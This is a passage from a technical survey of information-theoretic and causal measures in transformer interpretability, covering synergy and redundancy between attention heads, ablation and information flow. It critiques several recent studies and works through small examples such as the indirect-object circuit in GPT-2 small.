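| Both lengths vary at random, but whether they match stays fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
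| Each keeps its own length, unrelated to the other's | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows are as one would hope. In the third row, the heads are unrelated, yet they have more persistent synergy than the pair in the second row. G(12) = 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, G(1) and G(2) are both 0, and G(1∧2) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, for a total of 2 bits. Four of the other parts are −1 bit each, which keeps the sum of all 16 at 2 bits.

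This calculation is ours, but the result comes from a known problem with MMI, which counts independent facts of equal size as redundant. The error enters ΦID twice, once for the sources and once for the targets. A redundancy function that gives zero for independent facts, as the Bertschinger measure does, would give no persistent synergy here and 1 bit of persistent unique information for each head.

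It is unclear which function produced the published values. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula for I_min with a single target in their methods section, but they ran the calculations with code released by Mediano and colleagues and do not report its settings. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a 2026 follow-up by another group (Zhang, Shen and colleagues), uses the same two parts with MMI but labels it "I_min", so the name alone is not enough to identify the function used in the earlier study. The choice makes no difference for the unrelated heads in the third row, because both functions are wrong about independent facts in the same way.

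### The peak in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all the pairs it belongs to. They then ranked the heads on each average and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. This score was highest in the middle layers, which they call a synergistic core, and low in the early and late layers. The pattern held in all the model families and for DeepSeek's experts.

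They also treated the pairwise synergy and redundancy values as connection strengths in two networks of heads. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning short paths link most of its heads. The redundancy network was more modular, with tight clusters of heads. Luppi and colleagues (2022) had found the same contrast in the human brain, along with high synergy in regions far from sensory input and motor output.

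To find out whether the architecture alone produces the peak, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the analysis on checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The earliest checkpoints showed no regular pattern, and the peak developed gradually during training. This is good evidence that the peak depends on learning, but it does not show what the model has learned, since training also changes where heads attend and how steady their outputs are from token to token.

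The score is relative to other heads, so a high score doesn't mean that a head has more synergy than redundancy in bits. Some heads would score high even if every head had ten times as much redundancy as synergy.

### What else could produce the peak

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that reducing a vector to its length is a simplification. If a head writes one vector for French and another of equal length for English, the vector carries 1 bit about the language, but its length carries none. The length partly reflects how spread out the head's attention is, because an average of many different value vectors tends to be short. For an expert, the series of lengths may mostly reflect whether the model used that expert.

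We add that rescaling a head's value vectors also changes their lengths, even when a compensating change to the output matrix leaves the model's function the same. If the rescaling stretches only some directions, the lengths change by different amounts at different tokens.

The remaining objections in this part are also ours. The peak could arise without any integration of information, as the third row of the table suggests. Suppose two heads have unrelated Gaussian lengths, each with a correlation of 0.8 from one token to the next. Each length then carries 0.74 bits about its own next value, and MMI gives zero persistent redundancy and 1.47 bits of persistent synergy.

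If both lengths instead follow a common driver that hardly changes between neighbouring tokens, and each length also gets fresh noise at every token with the same variance as the driver, the persistent redundancy is 0.21 bits and the persistent synergy is 0.05 bits. Token position could be such a driver, because heads have more positions to average over as the response grows. Punctuation or a switch from prose to a list could also be one. The score would therefore be high for heads whose lengths are steady but independent, and low for heads whose lengths rise and fall together. Heads in the middle layers may simply have steady, independent lengths.

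A fairly easy test would be to pair a head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt, matched by position. This removes any interaction between the heads but keeps each head's steadiness and any trend with position that they share. If the middle layers still scored highest, the score would not be measuring interaction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such control.

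Generated tokens may also not be the right time steps. Most of the computation that combines heads runs from layer to layer within a single token, and a lag of one token misses it. At subsequent tokens, a head can affect heads in later layers because they can attend to its position. It can affect heads in its own layer or earlier layers only through the token the model outputs. Much of the dependence across tokens may therefore come from the text that all the heads process.

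Zhang and colleagues found a similar peak in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models. They used ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Their finding makes it more credible that the peak is a regular pattern, but the study uses the same head lengths and the same two parts of ΦID, so its results are ambiguous in the same way. When they measured only the lengths of MLP outputs, the profile was different, with redundancy stronger in the early layers and synergy growing gradually towards the later middle ones.

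The same paper also has evidence about the middle layers that doesn't rely on ΦID. It uses short sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A probe trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary transferred best to the other when it read what the middle layers add to the residual stream. Individual words were harder to identify there. The middle layers therefore seem to represent abstract patterns, but this doesn't show that synergy between head lengths measures that ability.

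### Removing heads and adding noise

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested how much the high-scoring heads matter by removing them one at a time, starting with the highest score. They measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and damaged models, averaged over the response. Both models received the original model's response as input, so early differences could not build up. In all four models tested, removing heads in this order changed the probabilities more than removing them in random orders.

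In a second test, they added Gaussian noise to the query and output weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they chose the most synergistic quarter, least when they chose the most redundant quarter, and by an amount in between when they chose heads at random. Zhang and colleagues found the same order when they removed heads from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

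Depth could explain all of these results. The high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from all layers. Removing most of the heads in a few neighbouring layers may do more damage than removing the same number from across the model, whatever their synergy. The middle layers may also matter more for reasons unrelated to the score. Zhang and colleagues skipped whole layers, without selecting heads, and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes.

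Both studies compare removing high-scoring heads with removing random heads or the lowest-scoring ones, which come mostly from other layers. A better comparison would remove high-scoring and low-scoring heads from the same layer.

Other researchers have found that removing some middle layers does a model little harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks tested need little integration of information. That is possible, and one could check it by running the ablations on easy and hard tasks in the same model.

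### Training half of the heads

The study's most ambitious claim is that training works better when it concentrates on synergistic heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by updating only the more synergistic half of its heads, only the more redundant half, or a random half, with five runs for each condition.

The three conditions did not differ significantly after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The synergistic half did best after reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems, where the model generates its own answers. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant ones. Hedges' g is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If runs in the same condition have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a g of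 5.0 corresponds to a gap of a little under 3 points.

The comparison with random heads is more informative, but its result is statistically weak. By our calculation, an effect size g of 1.4 with five runs on each side has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.04. The comparison with redundant heads shows a much larger effect, but it again confounds synergy with depth, because it largely compares training the middle of the model with training its two ends.

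Each run's result is also the best of several checkpoints. The caption mentions five evaluations but lists six, at steps 2,500 to 5,000, and the paper describes no separate validation set for choosing among them. If the fluctuations between six checkpoints were independent and normally distributed, taking the best would raise the average by 1.27 standard deviations. A condition with larger fluctuations would gain more, even if it were no better on average. Under the same assumptions, taking the best also shrinks the spread between runs to about 0.64 times its original value, which inflates Hedges' g. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real effects are probably smaller. Reporting the final checkpoint would have avoided the problem.

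Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of training by citing earlier work, which found that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But the two experiments also used different training data. Finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in the other also doesn't by itself show that the effects differ, especially with five runs per condition. The experiments are worth repeating with more runs and with halves matched for depth.

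### Redundancy among triples of heads

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports that groups of three heads are consistently redundant. The study covers GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 GSM8K problems. It represents each head by the sequence of positions that receive its largest attention weight. For GPT-2 and BERT, it uses only first-layer heads.

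Bouchaffra treats the heads as players in a game and assigns an energy to every group of them. The calculation assumes that all outputs are equally likely beforehand, that the input fixes each head's output, and that the observed frequencies are the true probabilities. Apart from its sign and a constant per head, the energy is then the joint entropy of the group's sequences. The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from cooperative game theory, is what a group has beyond all its smaller subgroups. For three heads it is

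Δ = H(X₁,X₂) + H(X₁,X₃) + H(X₂,X₃) − H(X₁) − H(X₂) − H(X₃) − H(X₁,X₂,X₃)

This is the interaction information with the opposite sign from earlier, so a negative value means redundancy outweighs synergy. The general formula in the paper's main text lacks a minus sign that its appendix includes. Without that sign, a negative value for three heads would mean synergy. The appendix version must be the intended one, because only it makes the value for two heads equal to their mutual information.

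The reported numbers suggest a more serious problem. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT have a value of 6.215 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 500. A pair gets this value if each head's sequence is different for each of the 500 problems. The sequences should differ, since they contain one position for every token and the problems vary in wording and length. The occasional value of 6.204 would fit if four pairs of problems shared a sequence.

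Bouchaffra's example for three heads in GPT-2, −5.403 nats, fits the same explanation. If two heads identify every problem, all the joint entropies equal ln 500, and the formula reduces to minus the entropy of the third head. One of the three heads has a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest values for pairs in GPT-2 are also about 5.4 nats.

Values at this ceiling would not change if we shuffled one head's sequences among the problems, so they are not evidence that the heads are related. We therefore don't think the study establishes redundancy among triples, at least not for BERT and GPT-2.

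The two studies don't appear to conflict. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also find that redundancy prevails in early layers, and Bouchaffra's triples in GPT-2 and BERT come from the first layer. The studies also measure different quantities. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measure part of the information that pairs of lengths carry about their own future, while Bouchaffra measures the difference between redundancy and synergy in triples of attention patterns, without time or a target. Even with perfect data, the first quantity could be positive and the second negative for the same heads.

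Bouchaffra also uses the mutual information between pairs of heads to decide which heads to remove. A head's importance is its entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with each other head in its layer. If all the other heads identify the problem, each of those mutual information values equals the head's own entropy. In a layer of 12 heads, the importance is then 6.5 times the entropy, so the method removes the heads whose attention patterns vary least between problems.

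That may be a sensible rule for pruning. Removing 20 percent of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38. When Bouchaffra removed fewer than about 12 percent, random removal sometimes worked better. The rule's success is not evidence of higher-order redundancy, because the importance score leaves out triples.

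### Images and questions

Models that answer questions about images have two obvious groups of sources, the positions that hold the image and those that hold the question. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, followed both through the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream separately over the image positions and the question positions. They reduced the averages with PCA, keeping 95 percent of the variance, and trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, to make the data approximately Gaussian. They then computed mutual information with the Gaussian formula and redundancy with a minimum rule.

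The data came from six kinds of question in the GQA dataset, with at least 900 examples of each, all answered correctly by the models. Information unique to the image positions was highest in the first layers and then declined. Information unique to the question positions rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up 82 percent of the total on average in the last layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the language representation early on and does its later reasoning in that representation.

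The trend is plausible, but the values in bits are not. The totals in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 range from 13.6 to 32 bits. The main text describes the target as the task label, which would need more than 12,000 equally likely values to carry even 13.6 bits. The appendix describes it as the logit (the score before the softmax) of the correct answer, which is continuous and has no such limit. But 20 bits of information about a Gaussian logit would mean predicting it to within a millionth of its standard deviation. Wu and colleagues also advise caution about the absolute values.

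The paper has other inconsistencies. The abstract gives a synergy share below 2 percent, but the share calculated from the paper's values for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 is 2.5 to 11 percent. The stated minimum rule always leaves one source with no unique information, yet most of the reported decompositions assign some to both sources.

The appendix also describes flows that transform a representation together with the target. Mutual information stays the same only if each variable has its own invertible map. For example, if x and y are independent Gaussians of equal variance, the pair (x, x + y) is an invertible function of (x, y), but its two entries have half a bit of mutual information.

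Blocking attention from the question positions to the image in every layer was meant to test the translation hypothesis. Wu and colleagues predicted that image-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. These are the last-layer values for LLaVA-1.6, in bits, before and after:

| Question type | Question-unique | Image-unique | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | 21.48 → 23.14 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 1.07 | 23.20 → 25.20 |
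| Logic about objects | 14.09 → 14.63 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 15.45 → 16.09 |
| Query an attribute | 27.98 → 30.63 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 29.02 → 31.93 |
| Compare attributes | 23.23 → 23.14 | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 24.40 → 24.24 |
| Choose an attribute | 13.73 → 13.27 | 2.33 → 2.47 | 1.85 → 1.76 | 19.18 → 18.77 |
| Choose a category | 14.17 → 13.79 | 5.20 → 5.43 | 3.50 → 3.37 | 30.56 → 30.29 |

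All three predictions held for only two of the six question types. The question-unique column seems to us a bigger problem. Blocking the route in all layers stops the question positions from receiving anything from the image, so most of their information about the answer should have disappeared if it had come by that route. Instead, it changed by less than 10 percent and rose for half of the question types. The damaged model may have based its answers on the wording alone, or the estimates may mostly reflect the method, but neither explanation supports the translation hypothesis.

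Xiu and colleagues, in the 26-model study mentioned earlier, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the last layer. They used the Bertschinger measure and took the model's prediction at each layer from the logit lens. Synergy usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened, and then jumped in the final layer. Language-unique information peaked just before the end and then usually dropped. Both studies included LLaVA-1.5-7B.

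The two studies use different sources, which could explain the contrast. Suppose an image shows a cup either left or right of a plate, and the question is either "Is the cup on the left?" or "Is the cup on the right?", with all four combinations equally likely. The answer is an XOR of the cup's position and the side named in the question. Xiu and colleagues take the embeddings that enter the model as their sources. Neither the image embeddings nor the question embeddings alone carry information about the answer, so the one bit of information about it is synergistic.

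Wu and colleagues use the states at each layer. By a late layer, the question positions have received information from the image and may hold the answer. If the image comes before the question, the image positions cannot attend to the question. The information about the answer now counts as unique to the question positions, although the model's computation is the same.

The jump in the final layer may also be partly due to the logit lens, which works better on that layer than on earlier ones. Xiu and colleagues left out the layer-by-layer results for two larger models because the lens gave no meaningful predictions before the end. Their method also assigns equal probabilities to the answer options if the model gives those options too little probability. If this applies at every layer, an early layer that favours the right option but gives most of its probability to other words is counted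 as having no information.

Xiu and colleagues' results for whole models are firmer. On two general benchmarks, models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. On two others, one of them about medical images, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43. Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two benchmarks and 0.46 and 0.40 on the others. In a repeat of LLaVA-1.5's training, synergy stayed low while only the connection between the image encoder and the language model was being trained. It rose once the language model itself began training on questions about images.

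Some researchers use the word "synergy" for quantities that are not information. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the image, the text or both with noise and compare a head's outputs by the angles between them. They call a head a synergy head if image and text both contribute and neither dominates, and they note that their synergy score is not a true measure of synergy. For example, a head might simply add an image vector and a text vector of equal length at right angles to each other. If noise inputs contribute nothing along these directions, image and text each score 0.35, and the head would normally count as a synergy head even though its synergy score is −0.21.

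## From statistical dependence to causal effect

Two heads can have the same mutual information with a model's output even though only one of them affects it. Apart from a few ablations, the measurements so far came from recording models during ordinary runs. Recordings show which values occur together. To find out which values later components use, researchers have to change a value and measure the effect downstream.

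### Two small networks

In the copy network, M is a fair bit that depends on the prompt, such as whether Mary or John comes first. Heads A and B both copy it, so A = B = M. The output Y copies A and ignores B. Since B always equals Y,

I(B;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|B) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

and A has exactly the same value. But if we force B to 0 or to 1, Y does not change. A probe on B would recover M perfectly, which is no evidence that the model uses B.

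Conditioning on the other head doesn't distinguish the head that determines the output from the idle head either. Anyone who knows one head's output already knows Y, so I(A;Y|B) and I(B;Y|A) are both zero.

In the split-message network, K is a second fair bit, independent of M. Head A outputs M XOR K, head B outputs K, and the output XORs the two to recover M. As in the film-review example, each head alone carries 0 bits about M and the two together carry 1 bit. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would therefore find no information about M, even though M reaches the output.

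### Information flow under intervention

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, a preprint that a journal published in 2008, replaced observed values with imposed ones. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(a) means that we set A to the value a, whatever its inputs are. The information flow from A to Y, with B imposed, is

I(A → Y | do(B)) = Σ_b p(b) Σₐ p(a|do(b)) Σ_y p(y|do(a),do(b)) log₂ [ p(y|do(a),do(b)) / q(y|b) ]

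q(y|b) = Σₐ′ p(a′|do(b)) p(y|do(a′),do(b))

This is the formula for conditional mutual information with interventions in place of observations. If we impose nothing, B drops out.

The formula requires a distribution over the values that we impose. Ay and Polani draw b from B's ordinary distribution, and a from the distribution that A has once we have set B. In our two networks, setting one head leaves the other unchanged, so a is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of b. The interventions on the copy network therefore include A = 0 with B = 1, which never happens in an ordinary run. Y follows A in every combination, so the flow from A is 1 bit and the flow from B is 0.

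In the split-message network, setting A to 0 makes the output K, and setting it to 1 makes the output the opposite of K. Either way the output is a fair bit, so the flow from A is zero if we impose nothing else. If we also impose B, A determines the output and the flow is 1 bit. The same holds for B with A imposed. The two flows add up to 2 bits, but the output's entropy is only 1 bit, so they are not shares of a total. Ay and Polani contrast this with a river, where one can add a tracer to the water and the separate flows add up.

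The flow measures how much control A has over the output, which is not necessarily information about M. Suppose M equals 1 in 90 percent of prompts, which lowers its entropy to 0.47 bits. K still makes A a fair bit, so the flow from A with B imposed remains 1 bit.

A variable can also have a causal effect on another without statistical dependence between them. If both heads copy M and the output is A XOR B, the output is always 0 and has no mutual information with anything. But if we impose a value on B, the output depends only on A, and the flow from M to the output is 1 bit. Something similar could happen in the residual stream, where components often cancel one another.

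### Cutting an edge

Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, treated an arrow in a causal graph as a wire that one can cut. The receiving end then needs some other input. They feed it a random value with the same distribution as A's ordinary output but independent of everything else. If B stands for all the other variables that Y reads directly, the distribution of Y after the cut is

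p_cut(y|b) = Σₐ′ p(a′) p(y|a′,b)

and the causal strength of the edge is the KL divergence between the ordinary distribution and the cut one:

C(A → Y) = Σₐ,b p(a,b) Σ_y p(y|a,b) log₂ [ p(y|a,b) / p_cut(y|b) ]

Here p(y|a,b) describes the mechanism that produces Y, so it also covers combinations of a and b that never occur in ordinary runs. In the copy network, the edge from A has a strength of 1 bit and the edge from B 0 bits. In the split-message network, each edge has a strength of 1 bit, but the two edges together also have a strength of only 1 bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that the measure was never intended to give each cause's contribution.

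Ay and Polani average over the combinations of values that their interventions create, whereas Janzing and colleagues average over those that occur without intervention. The two measures differ in Ay and Polani's variant of the copy network, where the output copies A when the heads agree and tosses a coin when they differ. The heads always agree in ordinary runs, so recordings from the two networks are identical. With B imposed, the flow from A is ¾ log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit in the original network. By our calculation, the edge from A has a strength of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits under Janzing and colleagues' measure. The edge from B has the same strength, compared with zero in the original network.

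Janzing and colleagues derived their measure from a list of postulates. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) describes one postulate as requiring that an edge's strength depend only on its source and the target's other direct causes. Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow fails their postulates even on graphs with three or fewer variables. The 2018 paper adds that causal strength is an average, which can hide large differences between individual cases. For example, a head that matters on only 1 prompt in 100 could have almost no strength on average.

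### Flow about a message

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, started from neuroscience, where researchers want to know which route information about a stimulus takes through the brain. They defined information flow from observations alone. They also required that if no edge carries information about a message M at one time step, no edge may carry any later, which they call the Broken Telephone property.

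In the split-message network, the output depends on M, but neither head's signal does. The obvious definition, that an edge carries information about M if its signal depends on M, therefore fails this test. We could instead require the signal to depend on M given the signal on one other edge, but this fails when there are two keys, because the dependence appears only given both. Conditioning on all the other edges fails when every signal has a duplicate, because a signal gives no further information about M once its duplicate is known.

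Their definition therefore allows any subset of the other edges. Information about M flows on an edge with signal X if, for some set S of other signals at the same time step,

I(M; X | S) > 0

The chain rule shows why this has the required property. The information that all signals together contain about M is the sum of the information each signal contains about M given the signals before it. If no edge carries flow, every term in the sum is zero, so the signals jointly contain no information about M. By the data processing inequality, no later signal can contain any either.

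The definition uses the joint distribution of M and all signals in ordinary runs, with M varying as the experimenter chooses. Both edges of the split-message network carry flow about M, since I(M;A|B) and I(M;B|A) are each 1 bit. Both edges of the copy network carry it too, because the definition covers where M travels and not whether anything uses it. The results for both networks, in bits except in the last row, are:

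| Measure | Copy network, A | Copy network, B | Split message, A | Split message, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, given the other head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flow to Y, nothing imposed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow to Y, other head imposed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength of the edge to Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flow about M | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In a transformer, the last measure would need coarsened versions of the signals, because every edge qualifies if each head's exact output identifies the prompt. It would also require checking many subsets. For each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, S can be any subset of the other 11 heads and the residual stream, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible sets.

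### Interactions between effects

Researchers who intervene on language models rarely compute any of these quantities. They usually ablate a head and measure the change in a score, such as the logit of the correct answer. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt drawn at random. Resample ablation comes closest to the cut that Janzing and colleagues describe, but it cuts all the head's outgoing edges at once.

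Ablating heads one at a time misses whatever depends on their combination. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris proposed a way to measure this in 2023. Let f(a,b) be the score when two heads output a and b. The interaction is the part of the score that remains after subtracting the average score, the effect of a for an average b, and the effect of b for an average a:

f(a,b) − E_A f(A,b) − E_B f(a,B) + 2 E_A E_B f(A,B) − E_AB f(A,B)

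E_A E_B averages over pairs of outputs taken from separate prompts, and E_AB averages over pairs taken from the same prompt. If the score is a sum of one term per head, the interaction is zero. If the score is the product of two numbers a and b, the interaction is (a − μ_A)(b − μ_B) minus the covariance of the two numbers, where μ_A and μ_B are their means.

If we code the bits of the split-message network as +1 and −1, its output is AB. The means and the covariance are zero, so each head's own term is zero and the interaction accounts for the entire output. In the copy network, A's own term accounts for the entire output.

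MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes less compute: ablate a group of heads together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. If the two differ, some of the heads interact, but if they agree, the interactions may be either absent or canceling out.

### The indirect-object circuit

A standard test case is indirect-object identification, in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of attention heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has occurred twice, as do induction heads, using the output of previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers name-mover heads away from John, so they copy Mary into the prediction.

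In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (June 2026), Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues applied an interventional decomposition to ten of these heads. For each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten, they ran the model with that subset intact and the rest of the ten mean-ablated. The replacement values were averages over 30 sentences with altered names. Their loss L is the logit of the repeated name minus the logit of the correct one, averaged over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts.

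For heads i and j, and a set C of other heads left intact, the interaction is

Δ(C) = L(C+i) + L(C+j) − L(C+i+j) − L(C)

Suppose restoring one head raises the logit difference by 0.2, restoring the other raises it by 0.3, and restoring both raises it by 0.9. Then Δ is 0.4. Each pair has 256 possible sets C. Aghilar and colleagues call the largest positive value of Δ the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value its redundancy. These are some of the averages by role for the 45 pairs:

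| Roles | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction with previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The extremes match the known circuit. An S-inhibition head passes on the output of an induction head, so each needs the other. A duplicate-token head and an induction head detect the same repetition by separate routes, so either can replace the other. The low redundancy in the first row is stronger evidence than the high synergy, because a maximum over 256 contexts can be large by chance, whereas a redundancy of 0.003 means the interaction was almost never negative.

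However, the paper's figures conflict. It reports that synergy and redundancy differ by at most 0.193 for any single pair, but the first row implies an average difference of 0.380 over four pairs. It also describes pairs with the same role as mostly redundant, although both rows for such pairs show more synergy than redundancy. An extension to 26 heads and 325 pairs again found strong synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads (0.475, against a redundancy of 0.045), so that result is more credible than the exact numbers.

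Aghilar and colleagues also compare each head's effect alone, with the other nine ablated, to its largest gain alongside other heads. Previous-token head 4.11 (head 11 in layer 4, counting from zero) changes the logit difference by −0.02 alone, but adds up to 0.44 with the right heads active. Name mover 9.9 goes from −0.05 to 0.53, and name mover 10.0 from −0.24 to 0.78. They describe all three as nearly invisible to single-head tests, which fits 4.11 and 9.9 better than 10.0. It seems reasonable that name movers depend on other heads, since a head that copies names can't favour Mary unless other heads have marked John as the repeated name.

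Aghilar and colleagues treat a head's score when tested alone as equivalent to activation patching, the usual single-head test. But ablation more commonly removes one head from an otherwise intact model, and the two tests can give different results. In the 26-head version, head 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.05 when it was the only one of the 26 heads left intact, and lowered it by 2.02 in its worst context.

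### Synergy of effects is not synergy of information

All these values are differences in logits, not bits. Raising the logit difference by 0.383 multiplies the odds of Mary against John by about 1.5, regardless of how much information the heads' outputs carry about the names. "Synergy" here means that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

Heads can be statistically redundant but have synergistic causal effects. Suppose heads A and B both copy the bit M, and the output is A AND B. In ordinary runs each head carries the whole bit, so PID gives 1 bit of redundancy. If we then set both heads to 0 on prompts where M = 1, restoring either head alone leaves the output wrong, and restoring both corrects it, so the effects are purely synergistic. If the output is A OR B instead, restoring either head is enough, so the effects are purely redundant. Recordings from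 ordinary runs are the same in both cases.

The result also depends on the replacement value. If we ablate heads by setting them to 1, the errors occur on prompts with M = 0, so AND becomes the redundant case and OR becomes the synergistic one. Aghilar and colleagues likewise treat the choice of replacement as part of the definition of what they measure.

Two heads can also have synergy without any interaction between their effects. An earlier section showed that two independent Gaussian heads whose outputs add have positive synergy, in bits, about their noisy sum. Yet changing one head's output shifts that sum by the same amount whatever the other head's output is.

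### Backup heads

Kevin Wang and colleagues found that some heads in the circuit act as backups. According to MacLeod and colleagues, these heads seem to copy the name only when the primary name movers don't.

Suppose a primary head adds 2 to the logit difference and a backup head adds nothing while the primary head works. If we ablate the primary head, the backup adds 1.5, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. Ablating only the backup doesn't change it, and ablating both heads lowers it by 2. Someone who tested the heads separately would conclude that neither matters much, even though together they provide the whole effect.

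Ordinary redundancy can hide an effect in the same way, even when no head changes its behaviour. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word in a long French sentence with an English word has little effect on the classifier's output, because the other words are still French.

Backups are harder to detect from recordings. If a backup writes nothing about the name in ordinary runs, its output has no mutual information with the answer, and PID on those runs gives no redundancy between it and the primary head. A researcher has to ablate the primary head and then measure the backup, or ablate both together.

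### What ablation can get wrong

Ablation may put a model in a state that no prompt produces. If a head writes one vector for French and another for English, mean ablation replaces its output with a vector between the two, which later components never received during training. Resampling uses the head's actual output on another prompt, but this may combine a French vector from that head with English vectors from all the others.

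The effect can show up in practice. In a one-week student project in 2023, cozyfractal and a partner studied which positions pass information to one another in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence. They set attention weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves weights that no longer sum to 1, and found most of the expected connections but also odd ones, such as an important link from "When" to "and". That link disappeared when they instead patched in the information from a sentence with three different names. They suspect that zeroing had damaged the model generally, which they call a "hemorrhage". They describe the project as lacking formal rigour.

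Aghilar and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that their quantity is defined as the loss under the intervention, so unusual inputs introduce no error into it. We think they are right about the estimate, but most readers would want to know how the heads work together on ordinary prompts, and the reply doesn't address that.

A component's causal effect may also not be specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, using two methods to estimate each component's importance. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage, with a difference in lost accuracy of only 0.7 percentage points for circuits from one method and 5.4 for circuits from the other.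 Their main experiments used zero ablation, and mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

The two methods also differed in which components they identified as important. The circuits they found for the same task overlapped by 23 percent (the percentage of components in either circuit that were in both). One method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56 percent. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

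A component can be necessary for naming Mary only because it is necessary for nearly everything. In the extreme case, a head writes the same vector on every prompt. Its output has zero entropy and so carries no information about any target, yet zero ablation could ruin the model's performance if later components rely on that vector. Mean ablation and resample ablation would leave the head's output unchanged, so they are better suited to questions about information, which concern how an output varies between prompts.

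### When observation and intervention agree

Observation is enough if the source varies independently of everything else that affects the target. A researcher who randomly puts Mary or John first, and keeps the rest of the prompt the same, has already intervened on M. The mutual information between M and a head's output then measures a causal effect of M on the head. In the copy network, M does cause B to take its value, but it would be wrong to infer from this that B affects the output.

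The same condition lets us compute causal strength from observational data. If A is independent of B, and B includes all other direct inputs to Y, then p_cut(y|b) equals p(y|b) and the strength of the edge equals I(A;Y|B). *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this relation, with actions that don't depend on the state, to measure how much a learning agent's actions affect its surroundings. The independence condition also explains why conditional mutual information gave the right answer for the split-message network, where the two heads are independent, and the wrong one for the copy network, where they are identical.

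Ay and Polani show that information flow also equals mutual information in a Markov chain. The residual stream, taken at all positions together, forms a Markov chain from layer to layer, so the two quantities are equal for the stream as a whole. But the stream's exact mutual information with the prompt is usually at its maximum at every layer, and the equality doesn't extend to individual heads.

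Recording a sequence over time is not enough to determine causal effects. Ay and Polani describe two processes that alternate between 0 and 1 and always have opposite values. In one version, each process copies the other's last value. In the other, each inverts its own. The recordings are identical, but the information flow between the processes is 1 bit in the first version and 0 in the second. Any measure computed only from the recordings therefore gives the same result for both versions. This limitation applies to the persistent synergy between head lengths that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured from token to token.

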